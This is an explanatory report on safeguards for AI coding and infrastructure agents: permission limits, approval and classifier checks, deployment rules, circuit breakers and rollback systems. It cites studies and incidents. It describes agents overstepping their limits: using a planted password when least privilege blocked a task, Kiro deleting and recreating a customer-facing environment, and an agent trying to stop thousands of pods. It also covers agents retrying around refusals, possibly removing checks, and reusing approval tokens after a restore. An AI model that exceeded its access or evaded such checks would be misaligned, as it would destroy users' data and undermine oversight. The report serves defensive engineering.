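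Control tasks exclude jobs that the restricted account could not do at all. One of the other tasks, adding a required currency field to the production orders, was almost the same as the online shop's request. Least privilege blocks this change by design, so a team that wants it done has to give the agent more authority or have the pipeline make the change under a different account. A restriction that blocks legitimate work without an approved alternative gives an agent a reason to look for an unapproved one, and agents used the planted password most often in this task.

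Tighter limits need not mean fewer finished tasks, however. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, tested five systems that decide whether an agent's tool calls can go ahead, using 97 ordinary tasks in areas such as banking. At each step they offered the system calls that the task needed and calls that it didn't, then measured how much unnecessary access it left open:

leakage = weight of the unneeded calls allowed ÷ weight of all unneeded calls offered

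The weights reflect possible harm, from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects other people or moves money. In one example, an agent has to read a landlord's letter and update a rent payment. Six of the unneeded calls have weights of 27, 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the heaviest is a transfer to an attacker. A system that blocks only the transfer lets through 9 of the total weight of 36, a leakage of 25%. A system that allows only the transfer has a leakage of 75%, even though it blocks five of the six calls.

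A system that blocked every call would get a perfect leakage score, so Sharma and colleagues separately measured the share of needed calls that got through. Two of the five systems had almost the same leakage, but the one with slightly less completed 37 percentage points more of the tasks. Another of the measured results was that one of the five reduced its leakage partly by refusing calls that its tasks were entitled to make. How accurately a system restricts calls evidently matters at least as much as how strictly it does so. The tasks were simulated office and banking jobs, so the gap may be a different size in deployment work.

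Rough arithmetic can help a team decide how much inconvenience to accept. Suppose a restriction blocks the shop's agent in 9% of runs, and an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends ten minutes resolving each block. The average cost is $1.50 per run. The shop would permanently lose about $1 million if the agent deleted the production orders, so the restriction pays for itself if it prevents one such deletion in every 670,000 runs. If the agent could touch only a $20,000 test database, of which $4,000 would be unrecoverable, the restriction would have to prevent one deletion in about every 2,700 runs. The case for strict limits is therefore much stronger in production than in staging, where a team might reasonably leave the agent unrestricted.

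Fixed permissions suit work that varies this much poorly. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* argues that useful agents need authority that can change. The shop's agent might normally have read-only access, then receive permission to alter the orders table on staging for ten minutes while it tests the migration. The production change could still go through the pipeline. This keeps the agent's usual access small while allowing occasional larger jobs, but a person or program has to decide when to grant the extra access.

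## Approval, automatic checks and gradual release

If an agent normally has little access and gets more only for particular jobs, its safety depends on who decides to grant the extra access and how well they make that decision. Outages at Amazon, which sells coding agents and uses them on its own systems, offer some evidence of what happens when someone decides badly or nobody decides at all, though Amazon disputes much of the reporting.

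### The Kiro interruption

In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to a customer-facing system. According to four people who spoke to the Financial Times, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the newspaper's report, says that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, although they normally would.

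Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said a misconfigured role had given an engineer too many permissions, and the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. Amazon called it brief but did not give a different figure for its length.

Amazon told the Financial Times that the deletion was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", but on the newspaper's account it was both. An agent that works under an engineer's role can do whatever the role allows, including things the engineer was never supposed to be able to do. Here the misconfigured role allowed the deletion, which Kiro chose as its repair. An engineer with the same role might never have used the extra permissions.

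Amazon also points out that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests that they had switched the requests off, but Amazon has not confirmed this. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for production access, so someone other than the agent's operator now has to approve it. This isn't an admission that the agent was at fault, because peer review catches human mistakes too.

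### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in early March, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). In the longest, on March 5, customers could not check out or see prices for nearly six hours. The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes". Roytburg reports that the newspaper saw two versions of the note and that the later one no longer mentioned AI.

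Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Business Insider, in *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool*, cites an internal review that named Amazon's assistant Q as "one of the primary contributors" to an incident on March 2. This may well be the same incident. If so, Q changed nothing itself, and the engineer, who was the check between its advice and the live system, did not catch the error.

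Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in the March 5 outage, more than 50 times as many as on March 2, according to NDTV's account of a Business Insider report. Amazon's internal documents reportedly attributed the outage to a production change that someone had deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. Amazon already had an approval process, but its software did not block a change that skipped it.

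Reports of the rules that followed also conflict. The Financial Times wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this to Fortune, according to *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026). Business Insider described a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers would need two reviewers for each change, a record in an approval tool, and a pass from an automated system that enforces Amazon's reliability rules. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports both the reset and Amazon's denial. The two are compatible because the denial concerns a special rule for AI-assisted work, while the reset applies to all critical changes.

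The broader rule is also more sensible, because a bad change does the same damage whether a person or an AI wrote it, and a rule covering only AI-assisted changes depends on engineers declaring that they used AI. The reports appeared as the reset began, so they can't show whether the extra reviewers prevented any outages.

### Whether people notice a dangerous request

A second reviewer helps only if they pay attention. Much of the evidence on this comes from Claude Code, which originally asked its user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A careful person would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. It is more telling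 that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, although they may reject a plan because they dislike the design rather than because they see a danger.

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Auto mode, in which a language model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

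The testers also rejected fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared, so part of the drop may reflect differences between fast and slow testers. The testers had nothing of their own at risk. Someone whose company's orders were in the database would probably check more carefully, but even a person who rejected three times as many dangerous commands as the average tester would miss more than half of them.

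Having a tired person check the classifier's work would add very little. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, which raises the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. They would have caught about 16 if the two checks had erred independently, so some commands are evidently hard for both to identify as harmful.

Code reviewers show a similar drift outside the laboratory. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests written by agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. Some of the extra approvals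 would be justified if the agents had improved, which they may have, but the study had no direct measure of code quality. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found the same change in behaviour but no decline in the language of the comments.

Careful code review and knowledge of the risks don't seem to make developers more careful about approving agents' actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Among developers who had heard of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. This second gap remained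 after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and click through more prompts.

Asking a person to approve every request can therefore be less safe than asking about only a few. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion by modelling a reviewer who tires, not by testing people. The rates from Anthropic's experiment allow a rough estimate of the effect. A person who sees every request might catch 5% of the dangerous ones by the end of a long session. Suppose a filter passes on only a handful of requests and misses 30% of the dangerous ones. If a rested reviewer catches 17% of the dangerous requests that get through, the total caught is 0.7 × 17%, or about 12%. That is more than double the tired reviewer's rate but still poor, which suggests that reducing interruptions alone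 won't make approval work.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode lets an agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because version control can undo the edits. Shell commands, web requests and actions outside the project go to a classifier, unless a narrow rule already allows them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It removes the tool output because it might contain planted instructions.

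The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags a case, the model reasons through it and can still allow it.

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff's agents | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
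| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the needless interruptions, but it also lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. That tradeoff is reasonable for work on a laptop but looks less attractive for production. If an agent sends 20 commands a day to production, the fast filter alone would needlessly block fewer than two of them. The 17% figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

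In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For instance, a user who said "clean up the PR" had not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Users who approve actions themselves have an advantage here because they know what they meant, provided they read the approval request.

Auto mode became the default on several of Anthropic's plans in August 2026, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) now lists it as the starting mode on every plan. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In one experiment, however, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The advice makes sense only if these reviews are rare, unlike routine approval prompts, and give the reviewer enough information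 to judge the change.

### A rename that replaces a database

The most common kind of approval prompt shows a raw command on a single line, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks among the least informative designs. For infrastructure, that command might be "terraform apply", which looks the same whether it will add a server or delete all the company's databases.

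A reviewer who reads only the code may do no better. Suppose the online shop's agent tidies up the names in the Terraform files and changes the label of the production database from "orders" to "shop_orders". In the pull request, this is one changed word on one line. But Terraform matches the files to real objects by their labels, and HashiCorp explains that it treats a renamed object by default as one to destroy and another to create. A shortened version of the plan might look like this:

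```
# aws_db_instance.orders will be destroyed
# (because aws_db_instance.orders is not in configuration)
- resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
    - engine = "postgres" -> null
  }

# aws_db_instance.shop_orders will be created
+ resource "aws_db_instance" "shop_orders" {
    + engine = "postgres"
  }

Plan: 12 to add, 7 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The new database would have the old one's settings but none of its two million orders. In a long plan, the deletion of the old database and the creation of the new one may be listed hundreds of lines apart, and the plan's last line looks like that of any busy release. HashiCorp's *Migrating Resources into a Module in Terraform* warns that such a plan can cause downtime or data loss. Smith's *A Terraform Rename Shouldn't Delete Your Database* (2026) opens with the same scenario, in which a reviewer skims the plan and approves it. Smith takes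 the example from the founders of Encore, who sell an alternative to writing Terraform by hand.

The repair is a few lines in the configuration, called a moved block, which tell Terraform that the old label and the new one refer to the same object:

```
moved {
  from = aws_db_instance.orders
  to   = aws_db_instance.shop_orders
}
```

With a moved block in place, a new plan should list nothing to destroy. Someone still has to read the plan, because a moved block doesn't prevent replacement for other reasons. In the forum post *When moved block wants to force replace the destination resource*, a user added a moved block and got a plan that would destroy one database and replace another because its version number had changed.

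The approver of this plan needs to see the deletions and replacements before the nineteen harmless lines. They also need to know that the object is in production and holds two million orders, when the last tested backup ran, and which request led to the change. Terraform's plan contains little of this, but a script in the pipeline can look up the rest. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) likewise suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action is recoverable.

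Approval should also apply to one exact plan. Terraform can save a plan to a file and later carry out only the changes in that file. If the pipeline makes a fresh plan after the approval, the new plan may differ from the one the approver accepted. The approver should also see a list of what the command will delete, as well as any argument the agent gives for running it. At DataTalks.Club, Grigorev had only the agent's argument.

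### Checking effects instead of commands

Ordinary commands have no equivalent of a Terraform plan, which previews changes before they are made. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that creates such a preview. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the proposed command there with the network switched off, and records what changes. A separate language model compares the changes with the user's request. If it approves them, the agent continues from the new state. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

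In one test, the user asked the agent to run a database migration with the command "make migrate", which also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had requested. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script.

The researchers tested this on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command did hidden damage. Each task had a "safe twin" with the same command and no damage. Without the report of effects, their approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins because it could not distinguish them from the dangerous versions. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of the twins and stopped the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks. Asking a model to predict the effects from the code also reduced harm, but the approver still blocked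 61.8% of the twins.

Wu, Chen and colleagues designed those tasks around hidden damage, which favours their method. The advantage was smaller on Hu and colleagues' SABER benchmark. When Caper replaced auto mode's classifier inside Claude Code, the share of tasks that ended in harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

The timing of the check also mattered. A rival system, YoloFS, showed the agent a summary of its changes after each command and left it to undo any damage. The agent was a poor judge of the results of its own commands, and 35.3% of the tasks with hidden damage still ended in harm, compared with 7.8% for Caper.

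Caper can't rehearse every action. It relies on copying and restoring a container, and a request to a cloud provider's control plane takes effect outside that container. For the PocketOS deletion, Caper could have reported only that the agent was trying to contact Railway. The test also used a language model as the approver, so it doesn't show that people would decide better with the same report. There is some reason to think they would, because developers in the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues who inspected diffs (line-by-line records of changes) were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings.

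### Rules, limits and circuit breakers

Some checks need no judgement when they run, because a team can write the decision down in advance. Software tests are the most familiar example, but they would miss the renamed database because they run the shop's code against a temporary database and don't check what Terraform plans to do to the real one.

A policy rule that checks the deployment plan would catch a dangerous deletion before it happens. Terraform can export a plan in a machine-readable form that lists the intended actions for every object. The rule might stop the process and ask a person whenever the plan would delete a database, a storage volume or a backup. It runs in seconds and, unlike a human reviewer, won't miss a deletion because the plan is long. The rule needs to be stored where the agent can't edit it, or an agent trying to get a release through could remove it.

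A limit on the number of deletions guards against removing more than intended. In 2017, an AWS employee repairing a billing system accidentally switched off too many servers and caused a major outage, according to Fortune (2021). Agents can make the same mistake. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand pods (small groups of containers) and to delete running jobs that were using hundreds of processors, before auto mode blocked it. A limit of ten objects per command would also have stopped it. The team would need to limit deletions per hour as well, since an agent can split a large deletion into many small ones. Neither limit would protect the renamed database, because deleting it takes only one deletion.

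A circuit breaker stops all further action when a measurement passes a limit, and keeps it stopped until a person resets it. Knight Capital's order router lacked one. Auto mode's version stops the agent and hands the decision to the user after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session. If no user is present, it ends the program.

The breaker matters because agents tend to look for another route after a refusal. If an agent keeps trying variants of a dangerous action, and the classifier wrongly allows each one with an independent probability of 17%, the chance that at least one gets through in twenty attempts is 98%. A breaker that stops the agent after three refusals lowers this to 43%, which is still high, and it can't help when the first attempt succeeds. The true figures are probably lower, because a classifier that blocks one variant is likely to block a similar one.

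The PocketOS agent sent its request straight to the control plane, so no check in a pipeline would have caught it. A rule against deleting databases is therefore strongest in the control plane, with a pipeline check as an earlier warning. Relying on the agent to stop and ask is the weakest option, because Ji and colleagues found that agents were barely more hesitant about production systems than about contained ones.

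### What gradual release can contain

Some faults get past every check before release. Gradual release limits the damage by giving the new version to a small share of users first, then giving it to more only if the measurements stay healthy.

Suppose the shop handles 6,000 checkouts an hour and a new version makes one in five of them fail. If every customer gets the new version and the team notices after ten minutes, 200 of 1,000 checkouts will have failed. If only 1% of customers get it for those ten minutes, about two of ten checkouts will have failed.

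Ten checkouts are not much evidence, however. The faulty version has an 11% chance of completing all ten, in which case the release would widen with the fault still in it. If 2% of checkouts fail even in a healthy version, that version has an 18% chance of at least one failure in ten, so the team can't treat a single failure as a sign of a fault. Waiting an hour would give 60 checkouts, with about twelve failures in the faulty version and one in a healthy one. That difference is large enough to tell them apart, but the wait delays every release by an hour. A larger business would need less time because it handles more checkouts per hour.

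Gradual release could have greatly reduced the losses from Amazon's March 5 outage, which lasted nearly six hours and reportedly led to 6.3 million lost orders. Exposing 1% of users to a fault for ten minutes is 1/3,600 of the exposure of all users for six hours, which would mean about 1,750 lost orders if losses were spread evenly. This estimate assumes that the fault could have been limited to 1% of users and that Amazon would have spotted it within ten minutes. It is unclear from the published accounts whether either assumption holds.

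The shop's currency error would have gone undetected at first because it caused no failed checkouts, and the first German refund might have come days after the release reached everyone. Only a measurement designed to find such errors, such as comparing each refund with the original payment, would have caught it early.

Gradual release can't limit the damage from a deletion, because the 1% of users on the new version share a database with the 99% on the old one. If the pipeline applies the plan with the renamed database, every customer's orders disappear at once, possibly before any customer has seen the new code, and halting the release doesn't restore them.

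Teams can make some data changes in stages. The shop could run its migration on 20,000 of the two million orders, check the currencies against the payment records, and then continue. A company with separate systems in several regions can change one region first. Amazon says the Kiro interruption stayed within one region, which shows the value of that separation, even though it wasn't a planned trial. But a company with only one production database can't safely test a deletion on a small part of it, so it has to stop the deletion beforehand or be able to reverse it.

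### Where to put each checkpoint

The delays in this table are rough, except for the automatic approver, where Wu, Chen and colleagues measured a median of 3.2 seconds.

| Checkpoint | Where it belongs | What it can stop | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approver | Before each command | Actions outside the user's request | About 3 seconds per command |
| Software tests | After each code change | Faults that someone anticipated | Minutes |
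| Policy rule and deletion limit | Between plan and apply, and in the control plane | Loss of stored data, mass deletions | Seconds |
| Human approval | When a rule or limit stops a production change | Deletions that nobody wanted | Minutes to hours |
| Gradual release | After new code reaches production | Faults that show up in measurements | Ten minutes or more per stage |
| Circuit breaker | Throughout | Repeated or rapidly growing harm | None until it trips |

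An agent that sends 300 commands would spend 16 minutes waiting for the automatic approver. A person who took 20 seconds over each command would need 100 minutes, and would probably stop reading long before the end. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, but the busiest developers may be the most likely to choose it.

Human approval is slow mostly because the work waits for someone to look at it. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours as reviewers gained experience, although they commented less. The pull requests probably spent most of that time in a queue. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code that agents produce.

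A team that requires human approval only for dangerous changes can avoid most of this delay and review work. If the shop's agents make 50 releases a day and one in 50 would delete or replace stored data, a person reads one plan a day. Even if the review takes half an hour and that release waits overnight, the other 49 go out on time.

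## Undoing what an agent has done

Even someone who reads only one dangerous plan a day will occasionally approve a bad one, so a team also needs a way to reverse changes that have reached production. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. It found more research on accumulating and retrieving that information than on recovering from mistakes, and called rollback, the return to an earlier known state, "the rarest capability".

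### Four kinds of action

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes by what it takes to undo them. The examples here come from the online shop.

| Class | What undoing it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading the fifty sample orders |
| Reversible | An exact opposite | Switching a setting on |
| Compensable | A new action that offsets the old one, at some cost | Refunding 80 dollars instead of 80 euros, then paying the difference |
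| Irreversible | No remedy, or one that costs too much | Deleting the only copy of the orders |

The same command can belong to different classes at different companies. Deleting a database is irreversible for a company without backups, compensable for one that has yesterday's copy, and almost exactly reversible if the cloud provider keeps deleted databases for two days. Some classifications are also debatable. Zhai and colleagues count a sent e-mail as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, but a correction does little good if the e-mail contained a customer's password.

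Zhai and colleagues prove that once an agent has taken a compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with what the user wants, no planning method can avoid the consequences. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions. It doesn't cover the decision to take the action, where a more capable model could help, but it does support their practical advice to change the tools so that fewer actions are irreversible.

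Undoing too much is also a problem because it throws away good work. In 1,008 simulated runs where the user changed the request partway through, Zhai and colleagues compared a full restart with a rollback to just before the earliest action that conflicted with the new request. The two methods produced about equally good results, but the full restart discarded 14.6 times as many completed steps.

### Sagas and compensating actions

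A database transaction, whose changes take effect together or not at all, works well for a transfer that takes milliseconds, but one that lasts for hours can block everyone else who needs the same data. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a job into a series of short transactions, T1 to Tn, each with a compensating transaction, C1, C2 and so on, that offsets it. They called the series a saga. The system guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

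T1, T2, …, Tn

T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

Either every step of the job succeeds, or the job stops partway and the system compensates for the completed steps, starting with the most recent.

Suppose the online shop releases its currency field as a saga with three steps:

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add an empty currency column to the orders table | Remove the column |
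| 2 | Start four servers with the new code | Delete those four servers |
| 3 | Send customers to the new servers | Send customers back to the old servers |

Step 3 fails because the new servers have an expired security certificate. No customers have moved, so step 3 itself needs no compensation. The pipeline then does the following:

1. It deletes the four new servers, which compensates for step 2.
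2. It removes the currency column, which compensates for step 1.

The order matters because the new servers use the currency column. If the pipeline removed the column first, any job already running on those servers would fail. Customers use the old version throughout. The shop can't recover the money it spent on a few minutes of server time.

Restoring a copy of the database from before step 1 would also remove the column, but it would delete every order placed since. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's airline example, the system has to cancel a booking by subtracting one from the current number of reservations, because restoring the number from before the booking would ignore other passengers' bookings and cancellations since then. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* also aims to leave later transactions intact, and allows the result to differ from what would have happened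 without the mistake.

A compensating action can go wrong too. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* recommends making each one idempotent, so that repeating it has no further effect and the system can retry it if it fails halfway. "Delete servers 41 to 44" is safe to repeat, whereas repeating "delete the four newest servers" would delete others. arc42's *saga pattern* warns that a payment that seemed to have failed can go through after the system has refunded it. It also warns against putting an irreversible step, such as an e-mail to customers, too early in the sequence. If the shop had e-mailed customers about refunds in euros before step 3, it would have had to send a second e-mail to retract the first.

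The cleanup of duplicates at DataTalks.Club was in effect a compensating action. It would have been much safer with a record of exactly what the agent had created, stored where the agent couldn't replace it.

A saga can't be reversed after a crash if the code for its compensating transactions is lost, so Garcia-Molina and Salem suggested saving that code in the database before each step takes effect. Agents have a further reason to do this, because the harness may shorten a long conversation and drop the details needed to reverse an early step.

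### Why a restored agent can pay twice

Many harnesses let a user rewind an agent to an earlier point in its conversation. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) points out that removing messages from the prompt does not undo file changes or requests to outside services. Some harnesses also restore files, but rewinding does not reverse a payment or restore a deleted cloud volume. The agent also loses its record of the requests it made after that point, so it may repeat them.

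*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a user who asks an agent to pay Bob $500. The agent makes up a reference number and sends the payment. It then contacts a service run by Bob, which returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The harness restores the agent to a point before the payment, and the agent pays Bob again.

Banks and payment companies normally prevent duplicate payments by ignoring a second request with the same reference number. An ordinary program can save the number and reuse it, but a language model writes a new request with a new number, so the bank treats the two requests as separate payments. Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank and Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten without one. Ten runs are too few to give a precise rate for other systems,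 but enough to show that the restore caused the second payment.

A restored agent can also misuse permission to delete data. In another test, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data with a single-use token. After the deletion, an employee restores the agent to the moment it received the approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data. An approval service that checked only whether the token was genuine accepted it again in both attempts, while a service that kept a list of used tokens rejected it every time.

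A loosely worded command could cause the same thing by accident. An agent that runs "delete the oldest backup" twice removes two backups, whereas repeating a command to delete a particular volume does no extra harm.

Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found at least 45 reports of problems with the side effects of tool calls. LangGraph can run tools again when it resumes, CrewAI has resent e-mails, and retries in n8n have caused repeated charges. According to the documentation for Google's agent framework, rewinding can't undo external effects. None of the 12 frameworks guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. Not every report involves a restored agent. One problem in Cursor, for example, was that undoing one agent's work also reverted the work of others. Popular frameworks attract more reports, so the number of reports is a poor guide to which framework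 is safest.

Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible calls outside the agent. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the log. If the call meant the same as an earlier one, the agent would receive the earlier response without repeating the action. If the recipient or amount had changed, the system would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch of work. They have not built or tested this, and the model could make mistakes. The harness could provide a simpler, partial defence by creating the reference number and storing it where a rewind doesn't affect it.

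A restore can also leave traces of an abandoned attempt inside the agent. Model servers often cache text they have already processed. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which the leftover cache changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the discarded text was no longer in the prompt. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case.

### STRATUS and its undo agent

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, designed a system of agents that repairs cloud services and reverses its own failed repairs. It works on Kubernetes, a widely used platform for running software across many machines. It measures the state of the service with a severity score:

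severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers, and a complete outage has infinite severity. A repair goes through these steps:

1. A detection agent finds the failure and a diagnosis agent looks for the cause. Neither has permission to change anything.
2. A mitigation agent plans a repair of at most 20 commands. It locks out other agents that could make changes and records the current state and severity.
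3. It runs the commands. For each change, STRATUS adds an entry to a stack, recording the command and the previous state of the object it affected.
4. It measures the severity again and keeps the changes if the score is no higher than before.
5. If the score has risen or the system has crashed, an undo agent works through the stack from the newest entry to the oldest and restores each object.

If a repair fails, the mitigation agent can try a different plan, up to nine times. The undo agent is simple because Kubernetes keeps a description of how each object should look and continually adjusts the running system to match. To reverse a change, the undo agent gives Kubernetes the old description.

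In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an agent installs a faulty version of a program and the severity rises from 15 to 30, so STRATUS undoes the change and the severity returns to 15. In another, moving work off a bad machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9, and STRATUS keeps the change. STRATUS undoes any repair that ends with a higher severity than it began with, so the severity after any number of repairs can't be higher than it was at the start.

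That guarantee has gaps that matter in production. The temporary rise to 18, which Chen and colleagues call "hidden", is hidden only from the other agents, and customers could still notice it. The score also counts alerts and unhealthy machines, not lost or incorrect data, so the shop's currency error, which set off no alert, would not raise it. STRATUS tries to prevent data loss by refusing destructive commands or making them recoverable, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss some destructive commands, and that perfect undo is difficult when a change affects an application's own data or an outside service.

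They tested STRATUS on 13 repair problems from a benchmark called AIOpsLab, using GPT-4o, a model that is now very old.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| STRATUS | 9 of 13 (69.2%) |
| STRATUS with retries but no undo | 3 of 13 (23.1%) |
| STRATUS with a single attempt | 2 of 13 (15.4%) |
| Best rival agent | 6 of 13 (46.2%) |

Retrying without undo solved only one more problem than a single attempt, probably because each failed repair left the system harder to fix. The sample is small, but this is useful evidence that undo helps an agent finish its work as well as limit the damage. But STRATUS took about 13.5 minutes per problem, compared with under four for the best rival.

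Chen and colleagues report that STRATUS solved 50% of the problems on a second benchmark, ITBench, compared with 9.2% for the rival. However, it solved eight of them by restarting the failing components, which worked because a restart cleared the benchmark's artificial faults. Many real faults, such as a wrong setting, would return after a restart.

### Snapshots of files and remote data

STRATUS reverses changes to infrastructure. Planarian (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers an agent's files, its running programs and the data it changes in a remote database. To save the files and programs, it pauses the agent's sandbox and takes a snapshot that copies only what has changed since the last one. For the data, it puts a proxy program between the agent and the database. The proxy saves the old version of every row that a command will change or delete, runs the command, and notes which rows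 it added. It does all this in one transaction, so the record always matches what the command did.

To roll back, Planarian stops the sandbox, reverses the database changes from newest to oldest, and then restores the files and programs. It keeps the conversation and adds a message saying that a rollback has taken place, so the agent can learn from the failed attempt. If the proxy can't find a way to compensate for a request, it refuses the request before it runs.

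The added time was small, at about 1% for system administration tasks and 3% for tasks that changed a remote database, partly because Planarian can take snapshots while the agent waits for the model's next response. Guo and colleagues measured these figures by replaying recorded sessions, with no customers using the database.

Planarian's guarantee also assumes that nobody else is changing the data. Suppose the shop's agent wrongly cancels an order at noon, the customer corrects the delivery address ten minutes later, and the team rolls back at 12:20. If the proxy restores the old row, it will probably erase the new address. Garcia-Molina and Salem warned about this mistake with airline seats. Planarian therefore suits staging, or a database that only the agent uses, better than a busy production table. The prototype supports only SQL databases, so it could not have reversed a request to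 Railway's control plane.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers less but provides better evidence of how restoring an earlier state affects an agent's work. It saves the conversation and the files in the agent's working folder each time the model makes a decision. When the agent gets stuck, it can pick an earlier point to return to and write itself a note about what went wrong. The researchers tested this with GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks.

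| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| No rewinding at all | 62.2% |
| Rewinding without the note | 51.2% |
| Rewinding the conversation but not the files | 43.9% |

An agent whose conversation was rewound but whose files were not restored did worse than an agent that couldn't rewind at all. Its prompt described the folder as it was before the agent's later changes. An agent would face the same mismatch if its conversation were rewound to before a production change. AgentRewind can't prevent this because it doesn't reverse network requests or changes to outside services.

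The gain may also be smaller on other tasks. Here, a program showed the agent which requirement it had failed after each submission, which gave it a clear signal to go back. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, AgentRewind raised the success rate only from 78.7% to 83.1%.

Many failures need more than a restore. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs they studied. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again after the restore. A note about the failed attempt might help in some of these runs, if the agent had identified the real mistake.

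### Soft delete and independent backups

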